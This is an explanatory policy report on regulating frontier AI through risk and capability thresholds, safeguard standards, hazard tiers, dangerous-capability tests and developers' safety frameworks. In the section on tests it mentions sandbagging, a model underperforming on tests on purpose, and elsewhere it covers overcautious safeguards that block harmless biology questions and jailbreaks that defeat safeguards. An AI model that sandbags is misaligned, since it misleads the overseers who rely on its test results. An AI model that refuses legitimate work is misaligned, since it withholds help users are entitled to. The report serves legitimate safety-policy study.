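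That freedom makes the regulator's job harder. An inspector can easily see whether a developer has installed a required classifier, but to check a claim that the risk is below one in 10,000, the inspector has to go through the developer's reasoning and perhaps make a separate estimate.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few accidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well why models fail, and the rarest events matter most. Critics also compare AI models to electricity, which has so many uses that no supplier could be held responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that criminal and civil courts already decide which consequences a person is responsible for, and regulators could do the same. They think the case for risk thresholds is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm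 and no company further down the supply chain could be held responsible for it.

Another objection is that developers will bias their estimates downwards. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having different people judge different steps of an attack, which should make it harder for anyone to work backwards from the answer the company wants. They offer no such remedy for disagreements about values, but they see this difficulty as a reason to start the discussion early.

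Whoever writes a risk threshold also has to define which harms it covers and over what period. American regulators once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic gas and blast). In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same overall. A government that copied the 30 for AI without noticing that it covered only one of three dangers would set its limit far too strictly. Counting only harm within 12 months of release would suit a company's yearly planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years.

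They advise using risk thresholds mainly to work out where to set capability thresholds, and then testing models against the capability thresholds. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform release decisions but not settle them. The experts in the survey similarly agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but they averaged exactly 0.00 on whether crossing one should automatically block a release.

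### Deriving a capability limit from a risk limit

To illustrate the derivation with invented numbers, suppose that ten groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that the government allows a model to add at most five expected deaths a year.

Added deaths = attempts × deaths per success × added chance of success

If a limit allows five additional expected deaths, and there are ten attempts that would each kill 10,000 people if they succeeded, the model may raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 5 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. This maximum increase depends on how many groups are trying, which is not a property of the model.

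| Attempts a year | Largest permitted rise in each attempt's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 200,000 |

If there are ten times as many attempts, the limit becomes ten times stricter. A developer has little idea how many groups might make these attempts, and an intelligence agency's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The next step is to turn the permitted rise into something testers can look for. Suppose an attack has five stages: planning, acquiring the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. If a group without AI has a 50%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 50% chance of getting through these stages, it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A permitted rise of 1 in 20,000 is 5% of that. If the model helps only with growing the agent, it can raise the success rate at that stage from 10% to at most 10.5%, which is the capability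 threshold. If it helps equally with all five stages, the limit for the growing stage is only about 10.1%. That case is probably more realistic, since Jackson and colleagues note that a model's abilities at different stages tend to improve together.

No current test can detect changes this small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 10.5% by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 58,000 people with the model and as many without it. For the attack as a whole, they would need about 6.4 million in each group. A realistic trial is far smaller and uses harmless stand-ins for the real task. If 100 people attempt a task with a model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which is 600 times the permitted rise.

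Safeguards make the threshold easier to measure. If they prevent nine groups in ten from getting any help, the limit can allow the model to help the remaining group ten times as much. That group's success rate at growing the agent could then rise from 10% to 15%, which an expensive but feasible trial with about 700 people in each arm would probably detect. The higher limit would hold only while the safeguards kept stopping nine groups in ten. If somebody published a jailbreak that all ten could use, the limit would drop back to 10.5%, and a model that had previously passed would be far over it.

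The derivation also assumes that the model does not change the number of attempts. If the model's reputation tempts one more group a year to try, but the model gives that group no real help, the group still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. That adds ten expected deaths a year, twice the whole allowance, and no test of the model's abilities would detect the increase.

### What later research has changed

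Since 2024, researchers have tried to supply better numbers for calculations like this one. Jackson and colleagues compare two main approaches, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Some researchers break particular attacks into stages and estimate the effect of AI on each. Others build Bayesian networks, maps of how uncertain factors affect one another, and use them to estimate the probability that the risk exceeds a given threshold.

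This is progress on method, but it hasn't made risk thresholds safe to rely on. Any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of the resulting figures may be lower bounds. This is a serious fault when a government wants to certify that a risk is below a ceiling, because that requires an upper bound. It matters less for other purposes, such as comparing safeguards. Two models of the same attack might produce very different estimates of the expected damage but rank the same safeguard as the most effective at reducing it. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement can be more useful for decisions than accurate totals, which are difficult to check because the catastrophes have not happened.

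Developers have also been slow to adopt explicit risk limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. In that framework, the developer promised to bring risk to an "acceptable" level but did not define the term.

The recommendation to test against capability thresholds still looks right, and work since then has largely gone into making the thresholds safer to use. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err towards caution. They would act when the increase in danger is substantial, before it becomes severe. For open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability. They would also draw firm lines earlier for biological weapons than for hacking, because new physical defences take longer and cost more than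 software repairs.

Raman and colleagues also propose a way to deal with uncertain test results. Suppose the limit is a rise of five percentage points, and a study finds a rise of three, plus or minus four. The best estimate is under the limit, but the true figure could be seven. They would have the developer run a larger study before claiming to have passed. This gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, since a larger study narrows the margin of error. For a similar reason, they oppose limits so low that any detectable effect crosses them, which would punish the developers with the most sensitive tests.

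### Required safeguard performance

A government could set a standard for a model's safeguards without limiting its abilities. For instance, it might require a classifier to block at least 99% of harmful requests in a standard test and no more than 1% of harmless ones. Without the second requirement, a developer could pass by blocking nearly everything. Testers can check both figures in days, and a developer that fails knows what to fix.

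A limit stated as a percentage of requests can be badly misleading, however, because an attacker who gets blocked will rephrase the question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A better standard would specify how long a skilled team must fail to get dangerous help, given a stated budget and knowledge of the safeguards. The result would still hold only for the methods the team thought of, so the government would have to repeat the test as new jailbreaks appeared.

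Raman and colleagues distrust safeguards enough to say that some thresholds should apply to the model as it would be without them. In *Risk Tiers*, an account of an expert meeting at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that an extremely capable system may be unacceptable no matter how many safeguards the developer adds, if attackers can remove or get round them. A standard for safeguards therefore works best for models that would do limited damage if the safeguards failed.

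### Hazard tiers

Biologists already match safeguards to danger in this way, using four biosafety levels for laboratories. Students can handle harmless microbes on an open bench at level 1, while at level 4 researchers working on viruses such as Ebola use sealed cabinets or wear airtight suits with their own air supply. Researchers look up the level for a microbe and follow its rules, so they don't have to calculate the probability of an outbreak.

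Caputo and colleagues discuss a similar scheme for AI, with tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". They would base the tiers on estimates of likelihood and severity. They think cybersecurity is a good place to start because companies already report attacks and small harms will probably appear before large ones. Where nobody can produce a sensible estimate, they would describe a scenario instead. The top tier would mean the whole scenario had happened, and the lower tiers would mean parts of it had.

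Because tiers have sharp cutoffs, a small error can put a model in the wrong one. The Oxford group proposes a safety buffer, so that a model that falls just short of a tier is placed in it anyway. The buffer should be wider where measurements are less accurate and in higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. The group also wants developers to classify a model repeatedly, from before training until after release, because new tools can make an old model more capable and new jailbreaks can make it less safe.

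Governments would have to decide how much choice developers get within a tier. One option is what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget, which lets a developer pick any combination of safeguards that brings the model down to an acceptable tier. This encourages developers to find cheap and effective safeguards. The regulator could instead prescribe the safeguards for each tier, which is cruder but works even without estimates of how much each one reduces the risk. Nobody can yet make those estimates very accurately, so a government would probably do best to prescribe a few essentials, such as protection against theft of the model, and leave developers some choice about the rest.

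The biological comparison is weakest at the first step, classifying the hazard. A microbe's properties are fairly stable and scientists can look them up, whereas even the developer of a new AI model has not finished discovering what it can do. The same model may also belong in the top tier for hacking and the bottom tier for chemistry.

### Limits that governments already set

Governments have been setting limits on dangerous technologies for decades, in quite different ways.

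| Field | Limit | Where benefit comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, US | Failures that prevent safe flight and landing: at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Not in the limit itself |
| Nuclear power, US | Damage to a reactor core: below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Large release of radioactivity: below 1 in a million | When the regulator chose its goals, partly by comparing nuclear power with coal |
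| Nuclear power, Britain | Death of a member of the public: unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Through the cost of further precautions, between the two figures |
| Medicines | No general figure | Weighed openly for each medicine |
| Dangerous pathogen research, US | No general figure; certain microbes and experiments trigger a review | Weighed openly for each project |

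A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test an aircraft for long enough to observe the permitted failure rate. Engineers instead show that a design meets it by multiplying the failure rates of independent systems. If three such systems each fail in one hour out of 1,000, all three fail together in one hour out of a billion. AI developers also layer safeguards, but they can't multiply the failure rates so freely, because an attacker who has beaten the model's trained refusals will go on to look for a way past the classifier, and may then tell others how to do it. The aviation figure also relies on one hour of flight being much like another, while an hour spent asking a model about recipes is very different from an hour spent asking it about nerve agents.

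The American nuclear figures come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which describes them as levels operators must show they meet. It puts the French limit for reactor failure ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The US regulator also has broader safety goals, which it uses when judging whether all plants need a new safety requirement. Koessler and colleagues take this as their precedent for using risk thresholds to set other rules. The precedent is sensible because these goals can do some good even when nobody can measure precisely whether a given plant meets them.

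Nuclear methods of estimating risk are harder to apply to AI than the idea of setting a limit in advance. In 1975 an official American study estimated the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it down into failures of pumps, valves and operators, and assigning a probability to each. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model used by the public.

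The numbers are the hardest part to apply to AI. A nuclear plant mainly endangers people who live near it, so the American goals cover individuals within one mile and the population within 50 miles, but a frontier model could endanger everyone. If a government applied the British "broadly acceptable" annual risk of death, one in a million, to each of roughly 340 million Americans, it would accept about 340 expected deaths a year from one model.

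Limits on accidents that kill many people at once seem more suitable, but they vary widely between countries and industries. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Dutch nuclear regulators lower the permitted probability faster than the number of deaths rises, and their formula gives one in 100 billion a year for 10,000 deaths. The derivation above allows five expected deaths a year, which is equivalent to one attack that kills 10,000 people every 2,000 years. That limit was already too strict to test, yet it is 50 million times more permissive than the Dutch rule.

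The British duty to make risk as low as reasonably practicable, which applies between the upper and lower limits, does carry over to AI. It ends only when the burden of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. An AI regulator could impose the same duty without knowing exactly where in the band a model fell. It could ask what further safeguards were available, what burden they would impose, including by blocking legitimate users, and why the developer had not adopted them. The duty makes decisions less predictable, since Britain's nuclear regulator has to judge each plant individually. Critics also complain that the principle is vague, makes people too cautious and stifles innovation.

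Medicines regulators accept serious harm in return for a large benefit. They approve chemotherapy drugs with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. They can do this because a company applies to sell a drug for a particular illness and tests it on patients who have it. A drug's side effects also don't depend on whether it is being tested. A frontier model has no single intended use, and its benefits are much harder to predict. Caputo and colleagues give the example of estimating how likely a specific system is to help cure cancer. They would leave benefits out of the tiers until researchers can measure them better. An AI regulator might still approve a model only for some uses and some users, as medicines regulators do with prescription drugs.

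Shipping regulators have tried to quantify economic benefit, using company revenue as the measure. They calculated how much revenue aviation produces for each death it causes and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of scientific advances.

Of these fields, research on dangerous pathogens has the problem most like that of frontier AI, since people worry about deliberate misuse as well as accidents. A 2012 US policy required a review of projects that combined any of 15 listed microbes and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a microbe more harmful or resistant to treatment. A 2017 framework for research that might create a pandemic pathogen went further and required reviewers to find, before the government funded a project, that its potential benefits justified the risks and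 that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

The question about safer methods would be useful for AI. If a developer could deliver most of a model's benefit to vetted users, a regulator could reasonably refuse to let it offer the same abilities to everyone. But the reviewers of a laboratory project have a written plan and know who will carry it out. A regulator reviewing a frontier model would be approving millions of projects that nobody has proposed yet. Fixed lists are also less reliable for AI, because a dangerous ability can fall in a category that no one thought to list.

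Raman and colleagues draw the line between limits and benefits in much the same place as the British rule. Above the level they call intolerable, they think no benefit can excuse failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid the harm. Below it, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing harms against benefits.

### Who should choose the number

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, while companies have to show that their products are safe enough. Koessler and colleagues want AI to move toward this arrangement because they consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits.

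Experts are less willing to let governments set thresholds alone. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that AI companies should set thresholds by themselves scored lowest of all 98 (−1.43), but governments acting by themselves also scored below zero (−0.42). Respondents preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were neutral about a compromise where governments set outer bounds and companies fill in the details.

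A panel of interested parties could reasonably advise on the number, but somebody has to be answerable for it, and voters can't remove a panel. Some of the information is also secret. In the derivation, the permitted rise depended on how many groups were planning attacks, and a government with a good estimate of that would be unlikely to share it with a panel that included the companies. The government could publish the capability threshold and keep the estimate secret, but outsiders couldn't then check whether the threshold followed from the estimate.

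## Measuring dangerous capability and benefit

A capability threshold works only if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. Testers can describe fairly precisely what a model did in a test, but estimating how much harm it would do in the world takes several further steps, each of which rests on an assumption.

| Step | Assumption |
|---|---|
| From the test score to the model's ability | The testers got the best out of the model, and the test was hard enough to show its limits |
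| From ability in the test to ability in reality | The test resembles real networks or laboratories, including any people defending them |
| From the model's ability to the user's | The user knows how to get the help, and the safeguards don't prevent it |
| From what users could do to what they attempt | Some of them want to cause harm and would find it harder without the model |
| From attempts to harm | Defences and damage turn out roughly as expected |

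If each step could be out by a factor of two, the final estimate could be up to 32 times too high or too low. Errors at different steps will often partly cancel, but not if they share a cause, such as a developer's wish to show that its model is safe.

Companies already estimate ordinary cyber risk in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues describe one method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, in which an analyst estimates how often attackers will try, how likely they are to succeed and how much each success will cost. Testing an AI model mainly helps estimate how likely attacks are to succeed. The method assumes that attackers are human and that their abilities change slowly. The EU's code of practice for AI developers asks them to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what would qualify.

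### Breaking into a simulated company

The AI Security Institute's hardest test of hacking ability, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network.

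According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The designers of earlier simulations had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. That makes a success more impressive, but if every model had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret because there might have been no way in.

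| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared this time with the five months the institute spent building the test. To estimate uplift, a government would instead need to know how long skilled people would take to break in without the model.

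Twelve successes out of 12 mean that the true success rate is probably at least 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed, but the institute notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. Even 12 failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. Still, the difference between the models is far too large to be luck.

The testers switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking requests. This was the right choice for measuring what the model can do, but the result does not show what a member of the public could do with it. The testers used a pre-release version in mid-November, and OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. A government would have to measure separately how well those safeguards work.

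A setup mistake also gave the models more access to the company's internal systems at the start than the designers had intended. The models had no passwords, but the institute describes the starting point as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The next version will test models from outside the network and from a foothold separately. Other features of the simulation could have made the task easier or harder than a real attack. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. It also had no internet access, which was a sensible precaution. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four developers had reached real systems during security tests over the summer.

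The absence of defenders probably matters most. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was monitoring the network and responding, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped notice. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tests of avoiding detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, which gives some reason to doubt that they would have. The jump from no successes to 11 out of 11 on Zero Energy therefore seems to have come from other skills, and it might be smaller on a network that staff were monitoring. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. Irregular's targets may have been harder than Zero Energy, or the extra starting access may have made the difference.

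Despite these reservations, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" and says they supported OpenAI's decision to give both models the highest danger rating in its own framework. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. That seems reasonable, because a model that reliably gets through a well-built network for $168 is dangerous even if a good security team would sometimes catch it.

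### What attackers have actually done

Attacks give some evidence about the later steps in the chain. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws coming to light. On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). These statements could all be true, because attackers could be using AI more without exploiting many more flaws. But a government that waited for visible harm before acting could easily be two months late.

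The NCSC also said that these attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The attackers mostly combined freely available hacking software with cheap open-weight models, or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Some resellers may have been supplying frontier models, but the attacks did not depend on the original research that made the Zero Energy results striking. Restricting GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have prevented few of these attacks. A test that correctly measures a dangerous ability may still predict near-term attacks poorly, because attackers use whatever tools are cheap and good enough.

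### Novices in a laboratory

In biology, the gap between test performance and real-world ability is wider because somebody has to do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do that work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use the internet alone.

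Using harmless materials, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no other instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results don't suggest that AI helped, but they are only weak evidence that it made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

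Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making novices' success rate anywhere from 26% lower to 160% higher, which is too wide a range to show whether AI would exceed the 5% rise allowed by the hypothetical risk limit in the previous section.

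Computer-based tests produced much more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A government that saw only this study might conclude that AI had more than tripled what a novice could do. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, and that laboratory skill is hard to convey in text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

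The laboratory trial does not settle the question for the models of late 2026. Participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only for the last part of the trial. Some of their failures came from models recommending the wrong genetic sequences and materials, which better models should do less often. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology had already reduced such mistakes, and they warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and the ingredients, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and a better chatbot will not necessarily teach people to handle cells. The physical obstacles may well outlast the informational ones, but this trial cannot show by how much.

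### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for helping people make known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes part of the evidence, from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered.

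Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews developers' safety documents, agrees with Anthropic's verdict but objects to how the company reached it. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have crossed the threshold. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled, yet Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed it. If each model is only moderately better than the last, a developer can easily keep reaching that conclusion, and Mowshowitz doubts that such tests would warn of a sudden advance. A government could avoid part of this problem by stating the threshold score before the test.

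An article on gentic.news makes a related criticism of the same thresholds as Anthropic applied them to the earlier Mythos 5. When a developer needs evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, poor measurement makes the developer more likely to conclude that it hasn't. The article proposes intermediate warning levels, at which developers would take more care before the evidence is conclusive. This bias probably did little damage with Mythos 5, because Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds anyway. A government that copied the threshold without that precaution would be more exposed to the bias.

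### Why tests run low or come too late

A patient user with better tools may get more out of a model than its testers do. The novices who had AI in the laboratory trial probably got much less out of it than they could have, since 40% of them never uploaded an image. Researchers also worry about sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it could.

Tests also become less informative over time. On Irregular's simpler network attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, but one of them failed Zero Energy every time while the other solved it in every completed run. An old test can also overstate a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Part of the difference may arise because older flaws appear in a model's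 training data. Keeping a benchmark secret, as the US government does with its cyber benchmark, reduces that risk, but outsiders then cannot check whether the test is still informative.

A model can also cross a threshold between two tests. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview completed one of the AI Security Institute's simulations in three of ten attempts, and a later version in six. Under a 50% limit, only the early version would have been acceptable. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions would produce a gap like this in the later one's favour nearly one time in five, but the later version also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved. A rule that required tests only for models with a new name would not have required a test of the later version.

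Building and running tests also takes time. The institute expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer than it did, and it has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards this year. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. An eight-week laboratory trial for every release would be slow and expensive, so a government will usually have to rely on quicker tests and run occasional trials to check what their results mean.

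### Leaving room for error

These problems strengthen the case for a safety buffer like the one the Oxford group proposed for hazard tiers, with the government acting at a score below the level it considers dangerous. Suppose the government considers a model too dangerous for general release if the model can complete a certain simulated attack in more than 50% of attempts. The test has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, skilled users might raise the model's success rate by another 10 points, and updates might add 15 before the next test. To allow for all three at once, the government would have to act at a score of 15%.

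Acting at 15% gives up a lot of benefit, because most models with that score would not be dangerous. Better measurement would recover some of it. If the government tested three times as often, it could cut the allowance for updates from 15 points to 5 and act at 25% instead.

The right safety margin also depends on which mistake is worse. If wrongly approving a model does nine times as much damage as wrongly restricting one, the government should restrict any model with more than a 10% chance of being over the limit. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should restrict only models with more than a 50% chance. OpenAI took something like the cautious approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra, announcing that it could not "rule out" the highest level of cyber danger. The burden of uncertainty falls on the developer if a model is restricted until the danger is ruled out, and on the public if it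 is restricted only once the danger is proved.

The allowance should differ by field. If a model fails a simulated attack 59 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 5%. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run, those 59 runs would cost about $10,000 in computing. A laboratory study could not achieve that precision for a similar sum. One with 153 people over eight weeks still could not rule out a rise of 160%. However, more simulated runs reduce only the error due to chance and would not make up for the lack of defenders in the simulation.

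### Counting what a model is good for

Governments have at least begun to run controlled tests of danger, but evidence of benefit comes mostly from developers, in forms that can't be added together. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. A regulator can't compare these remarkable achievements with a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack. There is no agreed measure of a frontier model's benefit, and each candidate measure leaves something out.

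**The number of flaws repaired** is probably the best measure available for cybersecurity. The head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project alone had repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). On a smaller scale, the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using frontier models to look for setup mistakes in a test copy of its research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

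A count of the software flaws a model finds gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight. It also includes flaws that people would have found anyway, and it doesn't show whether organisations installed the repairs. A better measure would be the number of serious flaws closed on machines in use before attackers exploited them, minus the number that defenders would have closed without the model. What would have happened without the model is hard to estimate, as it is with marginal risk. A regulator could estimate it by giving some maintainers early access and comparing their repairs with those of similar projects that had to wait.

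**Research time saved.** Time is easier to convert into money, and researchers already estimate it. The 15 working days in Anthropic's exercise measure benefit as much as danger, since a biologist with legitimate aims would save the same time. But the graders guessed that figure rather than comparing the results with those of a team that worked without the model. Users' opinions may not be much more reliable. In that exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet in the laboratory trial, people without AI became more confident over time that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less confident that it did.

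Saving time on one task may also achieve little if the delay is caused by another. In that trial, participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

**Blocked harmless requests** measure the benefit that safeguards take away. The public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made Fable 5 switch the user to an older model. Five months later, Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, praised the new version but warned that anyone doing real biology would probably run into its safeguards. A regulator would need a rate, which a developer could supply by having independent biologists review a random sample of blocked requests.

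Even an accurate rate would not measure how much users lose. If an older model answers instead, the user loses only the difference between the two answers, which may be nothing for a simple question and a lot for a hard one. Some users rephrase and carry on, while others give up. Some never ask again, and the requests they would have made are missing from any count of blocked requests.

Anthropic could directly measure how much its safeguards reduce what legitimate users get done. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and organisations have to apply for it. Anthropic could vet the applicants, give a random half of them Mythos immediately, and let the rest use Fable for three months. It could then compare what the two groups finished in that time. Hong and colleagues used the same method to look for danger.

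## Developers' own frameworks and the laws built on them

For now, most of the people who act on such measurements work for developers. Many developers have published a frontier safety framework, in which they name a danger, such as biological weapons, set a capability threshold for it, and state which safeguards a model needs if it reaches that threshold. When a new model is ready, staff test it against the threshold and decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

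Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability.

### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments got other developers to make similar promises. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it had chosen them. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

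The commitments gave governments a minor role. Companies were to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and to share details too sensitive to publish with the same actors. No government could reject a threshold, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its promise. Each company also decided for itself what counted as an "intolerable" risk.

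METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks. Most of the big developers define intolerable risk by naming capabilities, rather than by setting a probability of disaster above which they would refuse to release a model.

### How the thresholds compare

Companies describe the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) classifies a model's capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its nearest threshold at significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches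 the threshold if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, since updated, set thresholds based on outcomes. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe on its list if the company could not reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help without fully enabling the catastrophe, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

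So a model could cross one company's threshold and not another's, even with identical test results. An outsider could not easily tell which company was strictest, because that depends on how each interprets "meaningful", "significant", "severe" or "unique".

The companies also track different dangers. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for manipulating people's beliefs, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking skills, though its framework did not require it to.

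Once a model crosses a threshold, the companies require broadly similar safeguards. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against model theft. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main ones as a safety buffer. It then requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable.

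| | Dangers with thresholds | Where benefit counts | What a rival's release can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | In a published judgement on whether benefits justify the risks | Whether the company holds itself to its own industry-wide recommendations |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Not in the release test | The level of safeguards, under conditions |
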